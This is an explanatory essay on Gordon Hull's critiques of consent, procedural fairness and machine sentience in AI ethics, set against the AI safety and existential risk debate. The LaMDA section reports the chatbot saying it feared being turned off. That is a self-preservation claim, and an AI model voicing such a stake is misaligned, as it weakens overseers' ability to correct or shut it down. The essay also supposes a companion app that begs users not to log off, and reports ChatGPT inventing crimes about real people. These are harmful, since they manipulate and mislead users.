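# Gordon Hull on AI ethics, present harms and existential risk

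## Gordon Hull and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Gordon Hull is a political philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte who writes about privacy, intellectual property and artificial intelligence (AI). In his work on AI, he repeatedly criticizes how people frame the technology's problems. He argues that asking whether users consented, whether a system applies the same rule to every group, or whether a machine might be sentient can draw attention away from questions about power, labour and accountability.

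The complaint bears on an existing dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is research and policy work on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe accidents, misuse and loss of control as AI grows more capable. Advocates of the two fields compete for money and attention, and many distrust each other. Hull writes mostly about the harms studied in AI ethics, so applying Hull's arguments to the catastrophes studied in AI safety requires some inference.

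### From Hobbes to language models

Hull earned a doctorate in philosophy from Vanderbilt in 2000. According to *Gordon Hull*, a UNC Charlotte staff profile, Hull has worked in Charlotte since fall 2008. On a faculty home page, Hull also lists a place in the public policy doctoral programme, an affiliation with the School of Data Science and, since 2013, the role of director of the university's Center for Professional and Applied Ethics.

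Hull's work turned to technology gradually. The publication list on the UNC Charlotte site starts in 1997 with an article on Marx, Derrida and ethnic nationalism. In 2003 Hull published a chapter on the scope of "computer ethics", along with articles on digital copyright and online speech. Hull published work on library filtering software in 2009 and, with Heather Lipford and Celine Latulipe, on Facebook privacy in 2011. In 2018 Hull and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote about employee wellness programmes. Two 2023 articles deal directly with AI, one on biased data and one on sentient machines.

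Both of Hull's books are about power, though the first seems far removed from software. *Hobbes and the Making of Modern Political Thought* (2009) reinterprets Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher best known for arguing that only an absolute sovereign can end the war of all against all. Hull is more interested in Hobbes's concern with managing and channelling the productive energies of a population.

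*The Biopolitics of Intellectual Property* (2020) examines what kind of power copyright, trademark and patent policy exercises. Hull compares three answers: power as law, as the promotion of public welfare, and as neoliberal privatization. Copyright, for example, can be seen as a law that settles who may copy a book, as an incentive that gets the public more books, or as a way of turning the book into an asset and the writer into a small business. Hull argues that policy is drifting towards privatization, despite considerable resistance, and that this matters because people become the kind of person the policy presupposes.

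Hull credits Foucault, Deleuze and Negri as theoretical influences. He borrows most from Michel Foucault (1926–1984), a French philosopher and historian of prisons, medicine and sexuality. Gilles Deleuze, a French contemporary of Foucault, described a shift from confining people in institutions to continuously adjusting their access and options. Deleuze called this continuous adjustment "modulation", a word Hull uses in the title of his 2022 article on internet architecture. Antonio Negri was an Italian Marxist who wrote about the "multitude", a mass of people capable of acting together without a sovereign. Hull's book on Hobbes ends with the debate over the multitude, with Hobbes as the opponent.

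### Two camps and their quarrel

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers who also work on the dangers of AI. They thought the letter gave speculative risks priority over harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) starts from this episode and catalogues each side's objections to the other.

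An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one in this sense if civilization recovered. Bristow and colleagues point out that some people in AI ethics use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

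Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority; strong versions make it the overriding one. Many people who are not longtermists would agree that a person born in a thousand years matters as much as one alive now. Strong longtermists add a calculation about how many such people there could be.

An essay from global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, reproduces a famous calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. For a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in probability to be worth 10²⁰ lives, the future must be worth at least 10⁴⁰ lives. Against numbers of that size, any programme that helps people today looks negligible. A critic can doubt the 10⁴⁰ figure, doubt that anyone could detect so small a change in probability, or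 deny that moral reasons add up like this at all.

Longtermism's institutional history also contributes to the dispute. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) traces longtermism to effective altruism, a movement that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded to direct charitable giving where it does the most good per dollar. Its early causes were poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. Crary, a hostile critic, says that groups affiliated with the movement came to direct more than $400 million a year. But people can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism, because an extinction event would kill everyone now alive.

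Critics on the AI ethics side accuse safety researchers of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without data and of never explaining how the catastrophes would happen. In their view, the people worried about extinction are a small, wealthy and mostly male group from elite universities, who worry about it because it is the one AI harm that would reach them. The critics also suspect that each grant for existential risk is money that does not go to people already harmed by algorithms.

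Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss concerns about uncontrollable AI without argument, and often with insults. They compare fixing biased software while ignoring loss of control to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They also resent the charge that their concerns descend from eugenics, and some people outside the safety field agree that this charge conflates distinct ideas. Bristow and colleagues present all this as a stereotype they want to debunk. To protect individuals, they withhold some references, including the source of a remark that ethics researchers have political "pet issues". Their catalogue fairly represents what people complain about but is a poor guide to how often the complaints are justified.

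Even without caricature, the two communities disagree about both likelihood and values. Most people in AI safety expect that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics tended, when Bristow and colleagues wrote, to think the chance of this was negligible for the foreseeable future. On values, people in AI safety lean utilitarian and count everyone, including future generations, while people in AI ethics lean towards giving priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Better evidence about AI could in principle settle the disagreement about likelihood, but not the one about values.

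Even so, the two-camp picture describes the field poorly. Its terms are loaded. Discrimination is labeled "short-term" although it will be around for decades, and longtermism is itself an ethical theory, so the word "ethics" does little to distinguish its opponents. Members of both camps distrust technology companies, want regulation and support many of the same policies. Other groups belong to neither camp, such as the effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also takes a position that fits neither camp. The organization works on present and near-future harms and says that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to focusing solely on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and it finds gaps in longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them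 to AI's social and political effects.

Hull is also hard to place. Hull's subject matter and use of critical theory belong to AI ethics, but two of the main targets, consent and procedural fairness, are standard tools of that field. Drawing on Foucault doesn't put a scholar on either side. Kristian D'Amato, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, uses Foucault to rethink the central problem of AI safety, alignment, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want. D'Amato treats alignment as a contest within a disciplinary setting and would share the ethical burden among all participants, including the AI.

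### Power, norms and a credit score

Foucault accepted that power can work by prohibition, as when a legislature bans something and the police punish whoever does it, but he thought this familiar picture left out most of how people come to behave as they do. Schools, clinics, employers and statistical offices also shape conduct. They do it largely through knowledge, by sorting people into categories that people then start to act on and apply to themselves. The New York Times' *From A.I. to the Deep State, Michel Foucault Foresaw It All*, a centenary piece from 2026, describes language in Foucault's work as a "sinister" instrument of this shaping. That is too strong as a general description, because a vaccination campaign also shapes conduct, and Foucault's concepts do not by themselves imply that it is bad.

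Foucault uses "governmentality" to mean steering people's conduct through institutions, knowledge and the choices open to them. Biopolitics is power over the life of populations, exercised for example through statistics and norms. Hull reads Hobbes as the first theorist of biopolitics. A norm here is an average that has become a standard. Once a health service knows the usual weight of a two-year-old, for example, it looks into cases where a child's weight differs.

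A credit score shows how these fit together. Someone who has just moved to the United States takes out a credit card she does not need so that lenders will have a record of her borrowing. She keeps the balance well under the limit. Years later she no longer uses the card but keeps it open because she has read that closing it could lower her score. No law requires any of this. A company calculates her score by comparing her record with those of millions of other borrowers, and lenders and landlords use it to make decisions about her. She has learned to manage her finances with the score in mind, and may regard "good credit" as part of her character.

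She makes her own choices, with almost nothing forbidden, but other people arranged those choices and set their consequences (governmentality). The standard comes from statistics about a population (biopolitics), and the score is knowledge about her that did not exist until somebody built a system to produce it. The example is also a simple case of algorithmic governance, the use of computer systems to sort people and make decisions about them.

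### What "depoliticizing" means

Depoliticizing an issue means presenting a conflict over power or interests as a technical, personal or metaphysical question. Suppose a landlord turns a woman down because of her credit score. People might ask whether the score was accurate, which is a technical question, or why she missed a payment in March, which is a personal one. Either may be worth asking, but if the discussion stops there, it leaves out who decided that landlords may use credit scores, who makes money from them, and how a tenant could challenge the practice.

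Authorship is a good example from Hull of the metaphysical kind. By early 2023 a handful of academic submissions listed an AI system as co-author. In *Some Reasons to be Skeptical of AI Authorship, Part 1*, Hull (2023) treats "author" as a political category that societies have used to settle who answers for a text. Hull starts there rather than with whether a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, is the sort of thing that can create. Hull takes this view of authorship from Foucault's lecture "What Is an Author?", which ties the rise of authors to the moment when writers became liable to punishment. In a modern example from copyright law, a programmer who writes code for Microsoft is probably not the code's author, because the rules on works made for hire make Microsoft the author.

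The Microsoft case seriously weakens the idea that authorship depends only on who, or what, produced the words, since a corporation has no mind and can still be an author. It does less to show that the nature of the machine is irrelevant. Courts can fine Microsoft, but a language model has no money and no legal standing of its own, so the question of accountability still depends partly on what kind of thing the model is.

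To call a framing "depoliticizing" is to say that it leaves out a conflict. The credit score may still be perfectly accurate, and its accuracy still matters, since an error could cause the woman to lose a home. Whoever makes the charge should be able to name the conflict, identify the parties and show that the framing crowds the conflict out. Otherwise the charge would apply to any technical question, even the load calculations for a bridge.

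The distinction matters especially for existential risk. Bristow and colleagues explain that talk of extinction can serve technology companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting recruits and investors, and drawing regulators' attention away from copyright, surveillance and low pay. Even if they are right, this is a reason to ask who is steering the conversation, and it does not change the probability of losing control of an AI system. A high probability would also not settle who should have the authority to decide what to do about it.

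### The published record

The sources for Hull's views on AI are peer-reviewed journal articles, a 2024 interview, and posts on the group blog New APPS. The articles contain the arguments in full. The interview is direct about policy but offers opinions more than arguments. Progressive Geographies' *Beyond Leiter Reports* (2014) recommended New APPS as a collaborative and open source of philosophy news. The faculty home page of Hull (2012), which gives its latest edit as June 2024, links to New APPS and labels it a personal blog for which the university takes no responsibility. A website devoted to Foucault carries extracts from the authorship post and from a later one on language models.

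*LLM, Inc* (Hull, 2024) continues a series of exploratory posts on the "implicit normativity" of language models, Hull's term for the values they carry without anyone having stated them. Hull is especially concerned with models tuned with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. The post works through a dispute between the philosophers Jacques Derrida and John Searle over whether meaning depends on a speaker's intentions. Derrida held that any piece of language must be repeatable in indefinitely many other contexts, and Hull argues that language models depend on this property. The post uses the dispute to explore how a system with no obvious speaker behind it can still pass on norms, but it comes nowhere near a theory of AI risk.

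No title on the UNC Charlotte list mentions existential risk or longtermism. The closest is an old working paper on the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a serious danger before it has proof of harm.

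## What consent and procedural fairness leave out

Websites usually show people a notice and ask them to agree before collecting their data. This is the standard approach to online privacy in the United States. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls it privacy self-management, because it leaves people to protect their own privacy by giving or refusing consent. In *Successful failure* (2015), Hull argues that this approach fails to protect privacy but succeeds in teaching people to see privacy as a personal possession they can trade for other things.

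### Why consent underprotects privacy

Defenders of privacy self-management assume that people weigh costs and benefits rationally, and that their choices reveal how much they value privacy. In the first half of the argument, Hull accepts this economic vocabulary and tries to show that the model still fails, because users cannot know what they are agreeing to, they struggle to act on the preferences they do have, and refusing often means giving up too much.

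Privacy policies are vague, and companies reserve the right to change them. Clearer writing would help only a little, because much of the harm comes from inferences that nobody has made yet when the user clicks "agree". Canadian Tire, a retailer that also issues credit cards, found that customers who bought felt pads for their furniture were good credit risks. Nearly half of those who used their cards at one Montreal pool bar missed four payments in a year. Hull also cites Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), who used Facebook "likes" to tell Black from white users with 95% accuracy and gay from straight men with 88%. (These figures give the chance of telling apart one random member of each group, which is easier than picking gay men out of a whole population.) In the same data, people who liked Hello Kitty tended to score low on emotional stability, which a user has hardly agreed to disclose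 by clicking "like".

People also fail to get the privacy they want. Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin (2011) compared what Columbia University students meant to share on Facebook with what they shared, and found that 93.8% were revealing something they wanted to hide and 84.6% were hiding something they wanted to share. Offering more choices can make matters worse. McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that an American would need about 244 hours a year to read, once, the privacy policy of every site she visited. And a student who stays off Facebook gives up much of her social life.

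Hull draws on the legal scholar Scott Peppet to argue that even if users had perfect information and perfect control, privacy could disappear one voluntary choice at a time. Imagine five drivers who will cost their insurer $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 a year. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $300. It then offers any driver who accepts a tracking device a premium equal to her own expected cost. The $100 and $200 drivers accept. The other three cost $400 on average, so the insurer raises their premium to $400, and the $300 driver accepts too. The premium for the last two rises to $450, and the $400 driver accepts. The insurer can infer the last driver's cost from her refusal, so it charges her $500. It still collects $1,500 in total, but it now tracks four drivers and knows the expected cost of all five.

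Hull describes this kind of problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off. That slightly overstates the harm in this example, since the $100 driver saves $200 and may think the tracker is worth it. But the $300 driver pays the same as before and has lost her privacy, while the two worst drivers pay more. Asking each driver for consent doesn't settle whether the law should let insurers price this way.

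Self-management also overlooks how one person's privacy benefits others. Patients speak frankly to doctors because they expect confidentiality, and public health depends on it. Hull's other examples include the Supreme Court ruling that stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership lists.

### What consent teaches

Given all this, it is puzzling that lawmakers keep relying on consent. Hull explains this with Foucault's idea of subjectification, the process by which people come to understand themselves as a certain kind of person. A user repeatedly chooses between more privacy and less, in settings that encourage her to choose less. She gets used to that choice and starts to think that normal people make it. Her clicks then count as evidence that people do not value privacy much. If she loses a job over a post she regrets, the loss looks like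 her own poor risk management. Meanwhile, people overlook the role of the websites that sell her information. Hull describes this as "neutralizing and depoliticizing the distributional effects" of treating users' information as a source of profit.

Hull's argument depends on the premise that selves emerge gradually from culture and relationships. If people instead arrived at a website with settled preferences, a consent page could only record them. Hull takes the premise largely from the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2013), who also argues that privacy shelters the self's development from companies and governments that want people to be predictable.

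Hull has much better evidence that consent underprotects privacy than that it changes who people are. He supports the first claim with measurements, though many come from Facebook and from students before 2015. For the second he offers a plausible mechanism, but no comparison of, say, people who have clicked through thousands of consent pages with people who have not. Some of his evidence counts against the second claim. Teenagers deactivated their accounts at times when certain people were likely to be looking, students untagged themselves from photos after a night out, and a public outcry made Facebook withdraw Beacon, a feature that broadcast users' activity on other websites. People who had learned to see privacy as a cheap commodity would hardly have gone to such trouble. Hull reads this behaviour as resistance, which Foucault expects to find wherever there is power. That may be right,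 but it makes the second claim hard to refute, since both compliance and defiance fit it.

Another, more mundane explanation for why consent persists is that notices cost companies little and spare legislators from deciding which uses of data to ban. This explanation is compatible with most of Hull's politics and doesn't require a theory of the self.

Consent rules have also given people more leverage than the article suggests. Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of a person's face, and in 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users who said it had scanned theirs without asking. Those users obtained the settlement through a class action under a statute, however, rather than by each bargaining with Facebook alone. Hull's footnotes touch on the European version of this objection. When he wrote, European data protection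 law already contained substantive privacy norms, and the EU was drafting a stronger regulation, which the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, whom Hull cites, thought relied too much on consent. The final regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people withdraw consent and imposes duties that users cannot waive, such as keeping data secure.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

Hull's *Dirty Data Labeled Dirt Cheap* (2023) turns from people who click "agree" to people a system makes predictions about. It criticizes the focus on procedural fairness, which concerns how someone reaches a decision, such as whether a system applies the same rule or has the same error rate for each group. Hull argues that epistemic injustice better explains at least some of what goes wrong when AI systems mistreat minorities.

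Epistemic injustice is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a jury discounts a Black witness's testimony. Hermeneutical injustice arises when people lack shared concepts for an experience. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, a woman who left a job because of such harassment had trouble explaining what had happened, even to herself.

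Hull finds testimonial injustice in the statistical risk tools that most US jurisdictions use to guide decisions about people awaiting trial, and in "physiognomic" systems, which claim to read a person's character from her face or voice. Bender (2022) lists criminality, employability and political leaning among the traits that physiognomic systems supposedly predict. In both kinds of system, the target variable that developers train the system to predict is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to observe. Hull argues that these proxies are inaccurate and unjust.

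The law usually allows pretrial detention only if a defendant is likely to flee or commit a violent crime. But the risk assessment datasets that Bao, Zhou and colleagues examine in *It's COMPASlicated* instead record whether police rearrested a defendant and whether she missed a court date. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper notes that defendants often miss court because of work or childcare. The datasets don't distinguish a mother who missed court because her babysitter cancelled from a man who left the state.

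An invented example shows why arrests are a poor measure of offending. Two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the second twice as heavily, so an offender there has a 40% chance of arrest, against 20% in the first. If police never arrest an innocent person, the records will show 40 arrests in the first neighbourhood and 80 in the second. A score trained on these records will give residents a risk of 4% in the first and 8% in the second. The score forecasts arrests correctly, but it greatly understates offending in both neighbourhoods and makes residents of the second look twice as dangerous, even though the offending rate is 20% in both.

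The arithmetic also limits what an audit can find:

arrest rate = offending rate × chance that an offender is arrested

In the second neighbourhood, 20% of people offend and 40% of offenders are arrested, which gives the 8% arrest rate. A neighbourhood with twice as many offenders and ordinary policing would have the same rate, because 40% × 20% is also 8%. Checking the score against arrest totals therefore can't distinguish the two situations. That takes other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered.

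Some procedural tests would still detect a problem. If a judge detained everyone with a score above 6%, she would hold the entire second neighbourhood, including 920 people whom the police never arrest, and nobody from the first. Comparing error rates would reveal this disparity. A calibration test would not, because it only checks whether police arrest 8% of the people who score 8%, and they do. Neither test would show that the two groups offend equally often, because both use arrests to measure offending.

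Real records can be worse than these. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, describes predictive policing systems built on data from police forces that falsified reports, planted evidence and carried out unconstitutional searches. When police plant evidence, they may arrest someone for an offence that never happened.

Calling all this testimonial injustice stretches the term. In Fricker's cases, somebody speaks and a prejudiced listener discounts what she says. A court may compute a defendant's score before she has said anything, and a statistical formula has no prejudices of its own. The charge makes most sense if she tells the judge that she will be back on Tuesday and the judge relies instead on a score that partly measures how often police patrol her street. But then the judge wrongs her, and so does whoever chose arrests as the outcome to predict. Hull leaves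 these people out by describing the AI systems themselves as committing the injustice, which is odd for a writer so concerned with accountability.

### Categories and cheap labels

Hull finds hermeneutical injustice in classification systems such as facial recognition. Developers need a list of categories to sort faces, and Hull argues that almost any such list reflects racial and other stereotypes. Excavating AI, an essay on the images used to train AI, examines how people label pictures and how AI systems then use those labels to classify humans by race, gender, emotion and even personality. People who would describe themselves in other terms have no way to tell the system.

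The article's title points to the cheap labour behind the labels. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, many organizations get their data from crowdsourcing platforms, where contractors work from home, or from outsourcing companies with workers on site. It matters who these workers are. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023), 98 participants labelled images of people of different ethnicities and sexes. Their stereotypes influenced their decisions, and their demographics affected the labels they chose.

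Hull's central argument depends little on pay, however. His three main claims concern targets, categories and the limits of procedural fairness. If stereotypes get into a classification scheme almost regardless of how people make it, better-paid workers would apply the same bad categories. Low pay may well be unjust, but that is a complaint about how workers are treated, and the epistemic argument would hold without it.

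### Fairness research and the value of audits

Hull's contrast with procedural fairness is too sharp if he means it to cover fairness research as a whole. Bao and colleagues work on algorithmic fairness, and their objection to rearrest data is close to his. But they do confirm that researchers in the field often test new algorithms on the COMPAS data because earlier papers did, without considering how the criminal justice system produced the data.

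The concept of epistemic injustice adds an explanation of how the defendant is wronged. If she has suffered an injustice, and not only the effects of a measurement error in a dataset, she has a complaint against someone even if the judge releases her. Edenberg and Wood, in *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, bring the concept into fairness research to find the root causes of representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) turns several kinds of epistemic injustice into fairness measures. If that works, the two approaches are compatible, though a reader of Hull might worry that developers will treat the new measures as one more test to pass.

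Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, is closer to Hull and complains that the dominant talk of discrimination focuses too much on particular instances of harm. But the concept of epistemic injustice is also becoming so broad that it gives a judge little help with a risk score. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, counts among its sources both the false statements of generative AI and the exclusion of the global South from AI governance.

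Past injustice can make data inaccurate, as in the arrest example, but it can also create real differences between groups. If decades of exclusion from jobs really had led to more theft in one neighbourhood, an accurate score would reflect that without misjudging the neighbourhood's offending rate. Jailing more of its residents might still compound the old injustice, and better knowledge would not prevent that.

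In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin argues that well-validated risk tools are likely to be more accurate than judges, that their results should usually dictate the decision, and that this would significantly reduce detention without racially disparate results. This is a serious challenge to anyone who would scrap the tools. Judges see arrest records too, and a judge who thought the second neighbourhood five times as dangerous as the first would do more damage than a score that was off by a factor of two. Still, a validation study that counts rearrests as crimes has the same flaw shown in the invented example. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80% of public defenders believed the tools worsened racial disparities, although the survey measured their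 opinions and not the disparities.

Civil rights groups have combined Hull's kind of criticism with procedural demands. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* warns that the tools lend courts an undeserved look of impartiality and urges jurisdictions to reconsider them, then sets conditions for those that use them anyway. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) calls for independent audits and a clear understanding of how developers collect their data, and would keep proprietary systems out of pretrial detention and sentencing. The demand about data collection matters most in the arrest example. An auditor who asks how the arrests got into the data may find the extra patrols, which comparing error rates alone would miss, and a defence lawyer can use that finding in court.

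### Ethics principles and ethics washing

Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many lists of AI ethics principles, typically promising fairness, transparency and accountability. Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing", using the language of ethics to dispel public concern about their behaviour, and of "ethics shopping", picking the principles that constrain them least. Some critics would rather rely on human rights law, and others on theories of data justice. One reply is that a company's abuse of ethics does not discredit ethics, since the accusation of washing is itself a moral one. A published promise also gives employees and journalists something to hold the company to.

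The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) proposes a "power-aware ethics" of AI that addresses readers as political agents as well as scholars. He tells people in the global North that their everyday use of technology inevitably and involuntarily makes them complicit in the workings of large data companies. Hull's Facebook user is in much the same position, because her likes help build the models that sort other people. But complicity suggests responsibility, and Hull's 2015 article criticizes arrangements that make individuals responsible for risks they cannot control. The two views are compatible if the responsibility is political, since someone who cannot avoid taking part will not fix the problem by changing her privacy settings.

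Hull has commented separately on industry self-regulation, but in these two articles he mainly criticizes assumptions that the published principles share. The 2015 article, which predates most lists of principles, criticizes a legal regime and its assumption that people choose autonomously. The 2023 article criticizes a focus on procedure. Both arguments still apply to the lists. A company that promised to respect users' choices and treat groups equally could keep both promises by getting every user to click to consent and equalizing its error rates against arrest records. Heavily policed neighbourhoods would still look more dangerous than they are.

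## Why Hull calls machine sentience a political problem

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning able to feel. He had been testing it for bias, including religious bias. According to the Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, Lemoine said LaMDA had told him it had a soul and was afraid of being turned off, and he thought Google should get its consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on leave after he published his conversations with LaMDA. Curtis and Savulescu note in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* that the company strongly denied LaMDA could feel anything.

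Lemoine and Google disagreed about whether LaMDA was sentient. In *Unlearning Descartes* (2023), Hull argues that this question should not be at the centre of the debate.

### The Cartesian and Hobbesian questions

Hull says that a "Cartesian" approach has dominated AI research. The name refers to René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that no machine could hold a real conversation. People who take this approach ask what consciousness is and whether a given system has it. They treat consciousness, sentience and personhood as much the same thing, and count the use of language as evidence of all three.

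Lemoine's reasoning fits the pattern. He inferred from LaMDA's fluent talk that it had feelings, and from those feelings that it was a person whose consent Google needed. Either inference can fail. An article in Prospect explains that a program like LaMDA predicts the next word from records of human conversation, so it sounds sentient because it mimics sentient beings. The second inference can fail because a creature such as a mouse can presumably suffer without being a person who could consent to an experiment.

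The "Hobbesian" approach is to examine what follows from labelling something conscious. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes separated legal personhood from having a mind. He says an overseer can represent a bridge, much as a lawyer represents a client, although the bridge feels nothing and can't authorize anyone to act for it. The overseer's authority comes from whoever owns or governs the bridge. In *Thomas Hobbes on Artificial Intelligence*, Reither applies the chapter containing this example to AI and finds it broadly consistent with current law, which leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that create, deploy or act on these systems.

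However, Hobbes would not have dismissed LaMDA for being a machine, because he thought people were machines too. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), which applies his philosophy to machine learning, quotes his suggestion that all automata have "an artificial life". So a Hobbesian case against treating AI as conscious has to depend on the consequences of doing so, as Hull's does.

Hull would ask whether it makes sense to regulate developments in which AI systems behave as if they were sentient, instead of asking whether they are sentient. Alan Turing made a similar substitution. According to an essay in Aeon, he found "can machines think?" too ill-defined, and asked instead whether a machine could converse well enough that people would take it for a human. Unlike Turing's question, which is still about the machine, Hull's is about what lawmakers should do.

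They could, for example, stop companies from selling companion apps that beg users not to log off because the app will be lonely. They could do this without first finding out whether the app can be lonely. But if some later system did suffer, developers who had trained it never to mention feelings would have removed one of the few signs of its suffering.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Hull gives two reasons not to treat AI systems as conscious. Treating a system as the origin of what it does tends to hide the competing interests behind its creation, and so to harm the most vulnerable people involved. It also tends to make it harder to hold someone accountable for how the system behaves. Hull cites a Time report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

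Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back, and the chatbot says yes. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and he ends up in hospital. If people blame "the AI", the obvious remedy is a better AI. Someone who looks at the companies may find that the chain closed its telephone advice line to save money, and that the chatbot's developer knew from its own tests that the model made mistakes about drug interactions. Each company will want the other to pay. The patient needs a court to decide between them, and blaming the chatbot doesn't help him.

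It also matters which human takes the blame. In *Crash Test Dummies*, a later talk, Hull argues that people end up liable for harms done by systems they do not control. The clearest cases arise under rules that require a "human in the loop", such as a person who supervises a self-driving car. If the pharmacy chain has one pharmacist watching 300 conversations an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. Firing her over the warfarin answer would satisfy a demand for accountability but leave the chain free to carry on as before.

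Defamation law shows how much can depend on who counts as the speaker. Hull cites news reports that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real law professor and falsely told Australian voters that their mayor had been in jail for bribery. Under New York Times v. Sullivan, a 1964 Supreme Court ruling that Hull also cites, an American public official such as a mayor who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If ChatGPT is the speaker, the mayor has to prove something about the mind of a machine, whereas if the speaker is OpenAI, emails and testimony might show whether managers knew that their product made up crimes and released it anyway.

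Yet neither of Hull's reasons depends on consciousness as much as the article's title suggests. People say "ChatGPT wrote it" without believing that ChatGPT feels anything, and this already hides the Kenyan workers. Companies can also be held accountable for what conscious agents do. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist on her route, the law usually makes her employer pay. Hull claims only that treating AI as conscious will *tend* to hinder accountability, which is a prediction about how courts, journalists and the public behave. Researchers could test it by giving mock jurors the pharmacy case with and without expert testimony that the chatbot is conscious.

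Some legal proposals give grounds for the worry. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, quotes a European Parliament recommendation to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. A robot has only the money somebody gives it. If a manufacturer set up an electronic person with $100,000 and it did $2 million of damage, the victims could recover 5% of their losses, unless the law also required insurance or let them sue the manufacturer.

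The economist Yanis Varoufakis (2026), in *AI and the false consciousness trap*, makes a blunter version of Hull's argument. He thinks that ascribing consciousness to AI models strengthens the hold their owners already have over everyone else. His example is Javier Milei, Argentina's president, who intends to pass a law that would let bots set up companies, hire employees, sue people and donate to political campaigns. But the law need not depend on bots being conscious, since corporations already do all these things without being conscious. Hull's distinction between consciousness and personhood is useful here because it shows that opponents could prove that no bot is conscious without defeating any part of the law.

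### Who stands behind the text

Hull's February 2023 post on AI authorship applies the same concern to writing. Shortly before, the journal Nature had ruled that no language model could be a credited author, because authors are accountable for their work and AI tools cannot be. *Responsibility* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, lists what authors answer for, including the details of their research, their conclusions and their citation of related work. Hull adds that in intellectual property law the author is also the person who can get paid.

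Practical Ethics' *AI authorship responsibility is not required* (2024) objects that many human authors could not meet Nature's standard. A biologist may not know how her co-author ran the statistics, and may lack the training to check. If journals list her anyway, it seems arbitrary to exclude an AI system that contributed as much. This is a good objection to the idea that every author must be able to vouch for the whole paper, but it is weaker against Hull, who follows Foucault in tying authorship to liability to punishment. If the statistics turn out to be fake, the biologist can lose her reputation or her job even though she didn't understand them, while a language model has no reputation or job to lose.

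Foucault's lecture "What Is an Author?" supports Hull's claim that societies have used authorship to assign responsibility, but it gives no reason to want them to continue. The New York Times notes that Foucault imagined, with evident excitement, a culture in which writing would circulate anonymously and nobody would need authors. The punishments in his history also fell on people whose writing the authorities found transgressive, which does little to recommend the practice. Hull has to supply a reason himself, and cases like the warfarin answer provide one.

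It is harder to say who is responsible for a norm that nobody wrote down. The posts on "implicit normativity", including *LLM, Inc*, discuss this problem. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they typically convert people's rankings into a "gold" standard, as Carpenter (2023) explains in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*. For example, ten people might compare two replies to the man with the bad back, and six might prefer the one that reassures him to the one that tells him to ring a pharmacist. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the data no longer show that four people disagreed. After thousands of similar comparisons, the chatbot tends to reassure people, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

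Hull reads Derrida as criticizing philosophers who rely on the idea of a speaking subject. The criticism fits chatbots, since looking for a speaker inside one would not explain its reassuring tone. The developer still chose the raters, wrote their instructions and discarded the minority's view, and a court or a journalist can ask about each of those decisions.

### Signing a proof in 2026

Mathematicians now face Hull's authorship question in their journals. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by 16 researchers from 15 universities and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves authorship for humans.

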